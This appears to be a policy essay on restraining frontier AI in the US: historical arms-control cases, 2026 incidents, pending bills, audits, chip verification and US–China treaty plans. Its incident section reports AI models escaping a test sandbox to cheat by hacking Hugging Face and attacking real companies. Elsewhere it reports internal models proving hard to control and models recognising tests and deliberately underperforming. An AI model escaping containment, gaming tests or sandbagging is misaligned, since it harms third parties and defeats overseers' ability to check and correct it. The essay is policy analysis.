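The United States held back in the three cases where its leaders decided that they could accept losing. They had alternatives that served most of the same purpose, such as nuclear weapons instead of biological ones, or the 747 instead of a supersonic airliner. They didn't need to be able to detect cheating. Nixon renounced biological weapons although nobody could check what the Soviet Union was doing, and Congress gave up the supersonic airliner knowing that its rivals would continue.

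Getting a rival to hold back was harder. It happened reliably only with CFCs, where outsiders could measure violations, countries lost trade by staying outside the treaty, and poorer members got help. The Soviet Union ignored Nixon's example of giving up biological weapons because it could cheat without much risk of discovery. But detection wasn't enough on its own. The United States could have detected a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but officials were too afraid of losing the arms race to explore an agreement not to test.

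Five cases are too few to prove any of this. If each of the five conditions in the table were simply present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these cases could cover at most five. Several conditions also tend to occur together, so the cases can't show which mattered most. A cheap substitute, for example, reduces the cost of restraint and makes it easier to find support at home.

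Choosing different historical cases could support the opposite conclusion. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, although both thought their survival might depend on the balance of power. Their agreement suggests that rivals can hold back even when they expect a very large gain from competing.

### How AI compares

Many American officials expect the gain from winning the AI race to be closer to what their predecessors expected from the hydrogen bomb than to what they expected from a supersonic airliner. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, today's officials may be overestimating that gain, as the supporters of Boeing's supersonic plane did. But AI developers won't lose interest as easily, because frontier AI already has many paying customers, whereas Concorde struggled to find buyers.

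An American hydrogen bomb was dangerous to Americans mainly because of how the Soviet Union might respond, but a misaligned AI system could harm the country that built it even if no rival existed. In this respect AI is closer to CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer above the countries that made them. This makes restraint more attractive for AI than it was for the bomb. A government that took the danger seriously enough would have a reason to slow down without waiting for China, as it should in the high-risk version of the two-country game. However, scientists could show governments a hole in the ozone layer, while experts still disagree about loss of control.

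Cheating would be easier to detect than in a biological weapons programme, because a very large training run needs a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. But it would be harder to detect than a hydrogen bomb test. Outsiders can't tell from a data centre's power supply whether its chips are training a more capable model or answering customers' questions, and a finished model gives off nothing like fallout for them to detect.

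A hospital or software company could get much of the benefit of AI from existing models or from narrower systems built for one task. A general who expects the other side to have far better AI is unlikely to accept these substitutes. Truman's advisers likewise didn't see a large stock of atomic bombs as an adequate substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

That stock also made York's case for waiting strong, because it could deter the Soviet Union whichever country built the hydrogen bomb first. America's lead in computing power would help it catch up after a pause, but wouldn't necessarily protect it in the meantime. America's nuclear weapons would still deter a rival from doing many of the things it might do with better AI, unless that AI could help it find and disable the weapons.

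Within the United States, the supersonic airliner was much easier to stop than frontier AI would be. The government was paying for most of it, so opponents only had to block the next round of funding. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress would have to pass a law to slow them down, which is much harder. DuPont's change of position suggests that companies may stop opposing limits on a product when they can sell a replacement. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while frontier models make up nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business.

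Bundy thought a ban on testing the hydrogen bomb could have worked only before the first test, because afterwards at least one country would know how to build the weapon. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, understood this and asked the secretary of state in early 1952 to delay the test, but by then the programme had too much momentum. Similarly, an AI developer that demonstrates a dangerous new ability shows its rivals that the ability is possible, and they may need only months to reproduce it. An offer to hold back together is therefore most useful while both sides are still unsure whether the system can be built, which is also when there is least evidence to persuade them.

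## Have incidents and public alarm in 2026 made strong rules more likely?

Some people hope that a warning shot, an AI incident that does harm everyone can see, will supply the missing evidence in time. The danger would no longer seem hypothetical, and legislators would pass rules they would have rejected a month earlier. The thalidomide scandal had roughly this effect on American drug law in 1962.

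But an incident may not persuade anyone. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that developers can't reliably control their best models. If an incident is three times as likely when developers lack control as when they have it, the senator should raise the estimate to about 43% (0.2 × 3 ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8)). If the incident is equally likely either way, perhaps because an engineer forgot to switch on a safeguard, the estimate should stay at 20%. Most real incidents are ambiguous enough for people to disagree about how much they prove.

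Even a clear incident may change little if the company quickly fixes the fault and people lose interest. It may also come too late, since an AI system that can do enough harm to convince everyone might be able to resist being shut down.

### The cyberattacks

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had done it. The company had been testing their hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse.

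According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the models were trying to cheat on the test. They found a software flaw that OpenAI didn't know about, used it to get out of a closed test environment and onto the internet, and correctly worked out that Hugging Face had the answers.

Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had attacked three real companies. It had told the models to attack fictional companies, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet. One model broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code, and the software stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During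 Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from both developers had also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI's models pursued a goal in a way nobody intended, so their attack is a small example of misalignment. Anthropic found no sign that its models were cheating, and blamed human error. More worryingly, the first attack in Anthropic's case happened in April, and neither the company nor its victims noticed until July.

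Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the OpenAI attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter", according to AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, answered that the same abilities help people defend against attacks. Others suspected that OpenAI gained from making its technology seem frightening.

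Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender". His company had tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but their safeguards blocked the request, so the company used a Chinese model instead. People used the same incident to argue for slowing down, for carrying on and for sharing AI more widely.

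In July, a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that people were treating the attack as a "giant oopsie". But Republican Erin Houchin cited it that week as a reason for the FRONTIER Act, in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Four months later, Democrat Sara Jacobs was still citing models that "hack other companies' systems" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties also formed a group that will examine the causes of AI malfunctions for Congress. The group could help settle arguments about the next ambiguous incident.

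The attack can't take credit for the FRONTIER Act itself, because the sponsors had published an early draft of its main ideas in June.

### What Washington did without a new law

The Trump administration had begun to intervene before the attacks became public. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that allows developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Yet that same month, the government cited cybersecurity in forcing Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from the public. It let the model return two weeks later with an extra safeguard.

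This is good evidence that rivalry with China doesn't rule out every delay. But two weeks is short, the government was worried about hacking rather than loss of control, and an administration can stop intervening whenever it likes.

In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On the 12th, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump replied two days later that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question is fair, but because leaders rarely make such requests, there is also reason to take this one seriously.

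Later that month, Trump and six company heads signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord allowed for the possibility of future regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff objected that there was "too much profit motive" and too great a collective action problem for companies to police themselves.

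The White House has since applied some pressure to keep the promise. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

In early November, Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are compatible if Trump wants light rules that companies largely apply to themselves. His tone has changed, but the kind of law he seems willing to sign has changed much less.

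### What voters asked for

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In a November election exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved about 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

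The exit poll doesn't show how many people voted because of catastrophic risk, since a voter worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer. Congress can address that voter's concern without regulating frontier models. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from some of the costs of data centres, and no frontier safety bill has got nearly as far.

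The midterm elections made it much easier to get a strong bill through the House but left Trump with nearly as much power to stop it. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will therefore need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

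Some of the alarm now comes from inside the companies. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, but Anthropic said this would not make them safe.

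These employees know the models far better than outsiders do, although we can't tell from "many" what share of the staff agrees. If they are right, a law that covers only released models would miss the most dangerous ones.

### What the bills could stop

Commentators disagree about whether the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July, would set binding safety standards. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, says it sets "one public standard" for reducing catastrophic risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

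Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new regulator sets minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. A large developer must publish a plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. The very largest developers must also hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their plans are good enough. Breaking the reporting and audit rules can cost $1 million per violation per day, far more than the state laws allow.

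The verifiers must apply a general standard that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model could pass. King, who supports the bill, says it leaves the detailed technical standards to the verifiers. The July bill is binding, but its standard is broad enough to allow some very dangerous models. The reported changes in Trahan's revision cover state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build their successors, and none would add a fixed test that a model must pass.

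The July text lets the regulator raise, but not lower, the threshold of 10^26 computing operations above which the bill applies. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models could escape the law.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The federal AI testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require people to supervise AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

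Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Their bill's criteria for superintelligence include a model's ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Existing models help with AI research, and OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems. Depending on how courts combined the criteria, the ban could cover models much weaker than what most people would call superintelligent.

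| Proposal | What it could stop | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No fixed test for a model to pass |
| MONITOR Act | Release | The government hasn't approved the model | Approval for release may come after months of internal use |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, internal use and very rapid development | A model fails federal standards, or a developer exceeds set limits | Most of it starts 18 months after passage |
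| Superintelligence ban | Superintelligence, and advanced development for a time | A system meets the definition, or the new agency doesn't yet exist | A broad definition and little chance of becoming law soon |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is broad, but it depends on an official recognising an imminent danger, and a developer's own staff may be the first to see one. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, which looks like a serious omission after Axios's report.

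A narrower bill from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler would require developers to submit advanced models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. But if the agency didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. A dangerous model could therefore be released without approval because the agency had too few staff to complete its review.

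### Would a law take effect in time?

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, six months after the new members take office, most of it would take effect 18 months later, on 1 January 2029. If Trump vetoed it and the next president signed it in March 2029, most of it would take effect in September 2030.

The FRONTIER Act isn't necessarily faster. Under the July text, developers would have a year to publish their plans and arrange their first audits. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the bill passed in mid-2027, and the regulator took the full 180 days and then issued a licence immediately, the hiring deadline would fall around the end of 2028. The verifier's first report could come months after that.

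AI Futures Project expects these dates to be too late. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every forecaster thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that forecast, the main parts of the SAFE AI Act would take effect at least a year after they might have mattered most.

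The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047. By these forecasts, a law that took effect in January 2029 would come 18 to 21 years before AI reached that level.

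The two groups were forecasting different things, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but this can hardly explain most of the 20-year gap. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's incidents and much of the year's progress. AI Futures Project used newer evidence, but relied mainly on its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. Its forecast has also changed a lot. Previously, even its author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

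The 18-month wait is risky because legislators can't be sure which forecast is right. A shorter wait would cause developers some extra trouble if the panel is right, but a longer one could make most of the law useless if AI Futures Project is right. Congress could have the requirements that need little preparation, such as incident reports, take effect within weeks and give the government more time to hire its evaluators. The SAFE AI Act would already make the commerce secretary's emergency power available almost immediately.

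### Breaking the pattern or repeating it

The best evidence that politics has changed is that the federal proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act offered to suspend state laws for three years in return for federal audits. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws, and one would let the government limit the pace of AI development. Alarm seems to have caused this change, even as the industry spent record amounts on lobbying.

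Some Republicans have also moved toward supporting AI rules. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, and Republicans co-sponsored bills on shutting down dangerous systems and on government testing. In February, the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI safety bill, which then failed. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He may have won for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI didn't stop him from winning.

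Congress still hasn't passed a frontier safety law, which supports the view that nothing has changed. Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. That dispute could delay a law as much as concerns about China or company profits could, though it is unrelated to either.

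A strict bill is also weak evidence that a strict law will follow. The California and New York legislatures passed prohibitions on dangerous releases in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but neither prohibition survived the governor's review. The new federal bills are at a much earlier stage. Companies have had only weeks to lobby against the SAFE AI Act, and its sponsors are still asking for comments.

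Disclosure requirements are the most likely to survive. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that transparency and outside audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. An audit requirement would be progress, because it would go beyond the laws of California and New York. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use and its limits on the pace of development would burden companies much more, and opponents could use Trump's condition about China against both. If Congress required audits but left out those tests and limits, developers would have to tell the government more about a dangerous model but could often keep using it.

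## Which rules could withstand lobbying and rivalry?

A legislator who wants a safety law to last has to expect companies to keep lobbying to weaken it after it passes. Careful drafting can make that harder, but it can't stop a Chinese company from building what the law forbids American companies to build. Preventing that requires some kind of agreement with China and a way to check that both sides are keeping it.

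### Rules that are harder to weaken

Congress could write the threshold and the main duties into law, so that companies would need a new vote to change them. Regulators can change their own rules more easily. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes how American regulators in 2023 tightened the process for choosing which large financial companies need extra supervision, then in 2026 proposed partly reversing the change.

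A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as more models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 computing operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the 200 would be far from the frontier, so their developers would have a good case for raising the threshold.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, suggests in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that governments regulate companies instead of models. A company's duties would then cover everything it builds, including models it uses only in-house. The law would also have to cover firms under common ownership, or a company could move its riskiest research into a small subsidiary.

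Illinois will require audits, but the developers will choose and pay their auditors, who may lose a client if they report too many problems. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers. It could also keep its own inspectors on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

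An independent auditor can still miss a danger if the company restricts what the auditor sees. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes weighting hours of safety testing by the tester's independence and access. Under its illustrative weights, an hour with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour using the model as a customer would. A company that wanted an easier audit could therefore accept an independent auditor but lobby to restrict the auditor's access.

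Employees may know about a problem long before an auditor does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. If AI laws copied this formula but kept a maximum fine of $1 million, the reward could not exceed $300,000, which is little for someone risking a career at one of the world's most valuable companies. A company that got the fine reduced would also reduce the reward, making its staff less likely to report problems. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum reward that doesn't depend on the fine.

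Liability, the duty to compensate people a product harms, does not depend on a regulator that industry could capture. But Ball notes that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, and that courts award very different amounts for similar harms. State legislatures have also limited liability in ways few voters notice, for example by capping some kinds of damages or protecting products that met federal standards. A weak federal AI standard could therefore weaken liability too, if complying with it protected developers from lawsuits.

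Emergency powers work best if officials have decided how to use them before the emergency. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes automatic triggers that would require a developer to tighten controls immediately if its model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed test, perhaps by cutting the model off from the internet. Experts independent of the company would already have a plan for what to do next. The restriction would take effect without the government having to argue for it, and the company would have to make the case for lifting it.

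Companies would presumably lobby for triggers that their models were unlikely to reach. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. The proposal would also start as a voluntary pilot, because the agencies it would rely on cannot make companies report.

### Private regulators

Ball doubts that a single government agency could keep up with AI. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers, with the bodies competing on cost and methods. A developer that chose to join and met the standard would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares this to phone fraud, where the victims can't sue the phone company. A developer could still be sued if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

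Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose the most lenient certifier. The proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government supervising the certifiers well, and companies can lobby the government too. A developer could also decline to join if it thought lawsuits would cost less than the precautions. The FRONTIER Act has a similar system of licensed verifiers, but at least the largest developers could not opt out.

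*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* points out that a trick for getting around one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models. A company-by-company review could miss this danger, because a private regulator might see only its own clients. A public office could fix this weakness without replacing private governance by collecting reports from all the private regulators and warning everyone.

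### Promises that depend on China

Congress could pass a law that limits American developers only after China imposes a matching limit. Such a law would suit the medium-risk version of the two-country game, in which each side should stop if the other does. It would also test the China argument, because anyone who opposes a limit only because China won't accept one should have no reason to oppose this law.

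If the law let a president who opposed the limit decide whether China had complied, the president could always find China's efforts inadequate. The law could instead specify the evidence required, such as a report from inspectors. Each country might also wait for the other to go first.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks this is fairly safe because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a less optimistic estimate, that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Even so, the United States could risk a two-month limit that expired unless China matched it,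 since this would put only two months of its lead at stake.

### Two plans for slowing down

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a much more ambitious plan called *AI 2040*. It describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In this scenario, known as Plan A, the United States and China agree to put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Existing companies keep developing AI, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together.

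In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to control more powerful systems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. China agrees partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The plan puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

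The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the treaty's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI.

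Both plans deal with rivalry directly. They would do less about dilution, because companies could lobby their governments over where to set the ceiling or what to exempt.

### Finding the chips

Under either plan, inspectors would have to find the chips and then work out what they were being used for. New chips are easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Someone might steal chips on the way, but a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today.

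Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large sites and had no power to inspect anything.

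Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 top-end chips. Smaller data centres may look like any other building, so governments would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers to find them.

AI Futures Project thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan. Missing 1.5% of the chips Epoch AI counted would leave about 300,000 hidden. AI Futures Project expects that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan has an end date.

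### Checking what the chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check whether a data centre is training a forbidden model:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what they compute
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
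- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

For example, a developer could declare how it trained a model, and inspectors could repeat a random part of the training on a computer both sides trust. They could then compare all the declared work with the data centre's electricity use. The comparison has to be accurate. A site with 10,000 chips provides 10 million chip-hours in about six weeks. If the developer can't account for 10% of that time, the missing million chip-hours would allow about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice the MIRI treaty's limit. This assumes each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100.

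Inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology either. Baker and colleagues think developers could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, inspectors could insist that a developer switch off any chips the inspectors can't check, which would be reliable but expensive.

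Kokotajlo's team expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Cost is therefore a much smaller obstacle than getting either government to admit the other's inspectors.

### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so the MIRI treaty could safely leave them unmonitored at first. After four more years of progress at that rate, developers would need only about 1/81 as much computing for the same result, which the 16 chips could achieve in 18 days.

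Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI becomes cheaper. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would keep working longer.

The MIRI treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Such a ban would be extremely hard to verify. Scher cites a study which found that researchers used fewer than eight top-end chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Inspectors can't find every set of eight chips, so they would have to watch the people with the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands of them. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. AI systems may also soon do much of the research themselves.

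### Enforcement inside China

Chinese leaders could sign an agreement sincerely and still have trouble enforcing it. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to overlook its violations.

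This is a strong argument against relying on reports from local officials, but a weaker one against an agreement that includes inspections. International inspectors already visit some Chinese nuclear facilities. Foreign inspectors at data centres might also help China's central government find out what local officials were hiding.

### Who would hold the power

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new technique, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. If that fails, each country can destroy the other's data centres. The critique also warns that governments with physical access to AI computing could read almost everything people ask AI systems, since the plan guarantees privacy for only a small part of it.

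A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse without a deal. Alexander adds, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that American rules on addictive medicines already require registration and inspections from the factory to the pharmacy. But he concedes that Plan A's ban on new models with public weights is a real loss of freedom, and that a government could adopt the ban but drop the plan's requirement to publish AI research, which is meant to spread power. Dropping that requirement would dilute the treaty to the benefit of the governments themselves.

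Scher and colleagues make a similar defence of the MIRI treaty. They accept that governments could abuse its powers, but say that without it, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This defence is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else would be accepting new government powers for very little benefit.

### If the agreement breaks down

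Plan A holds back AI software while the world keeps building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. If the Plan A deal collapsed in 2033, a runaway improvement that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same improvement could take less than a day.

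The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this. The US would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the US. Forethought doubts that a president would carry out the threat, because the other side would retaliate and both economies would lose most of their industry. Companies would also lobby against the arrangement, and Nvidia has already got chip controls loosened with far less at stake.

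Forethought would limit new chips and data centres first and let software improve slowly. But a secret project could copy better software much more easily than it could get more chips. Forethought supports a slowdown and isn't sure which version is safer. It makes the good point that governments could later allow more data centres much more easily than they could persuade anyone to demolish them.

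### The cost of waiting

A long slowdown would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million preventable deaths, equal to nearly 4% of the people now alive. Counting only those now alive, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about four percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should therefore reject the delay, while someone who puts it at 20% and thinks the delay would halve it should accept.

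The assumption about deaths is invented and probably generous, since even the best medicine takes time to reach people. A slowdown also wouldn't take away existing AI. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at its present level would still, over 20 years, change society about as much as the internet did. Alexander points out that the case for continuing a delay weakens over time, because the remaining danger from AI falls while people stay exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might have helped prevent.

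### What the United States could do alone

The measures differ greatly in how much of the American lead they would use up:

| Measure | What the United States would give up by acting alone | Does it need China? |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, whistleblower rewards, emergency plans | Some money and staff time | No |
| Chip tracking and research on verification | A little money | No |
| Holding back a model that fails a safety test | Weeks of sales, or research time if the company can't use the model either | Not if the danger is high |
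| A limit on the computing power companies use for research | Part of the lead | Not for a short trial, but probably for a lasting limit |
| A halt to frontier training for several years | Probably all of the lead | Yes |
| A worldwide ban on research into more capable AI | All of the lead, if others continued | Yes |

The measures in the first two rows make sense even to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Noahpinion chose the proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) partly because they would have little downside if the feared risks never appeared and would not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. One aim is to speed up the development of verification technology.

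That work is urgent if a slowdown might ever be necessary. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one to two years to prepare. If the two governments waited for a crisis before starting, they would have to trust each other for that long, or switch off every chip they couldn't check.
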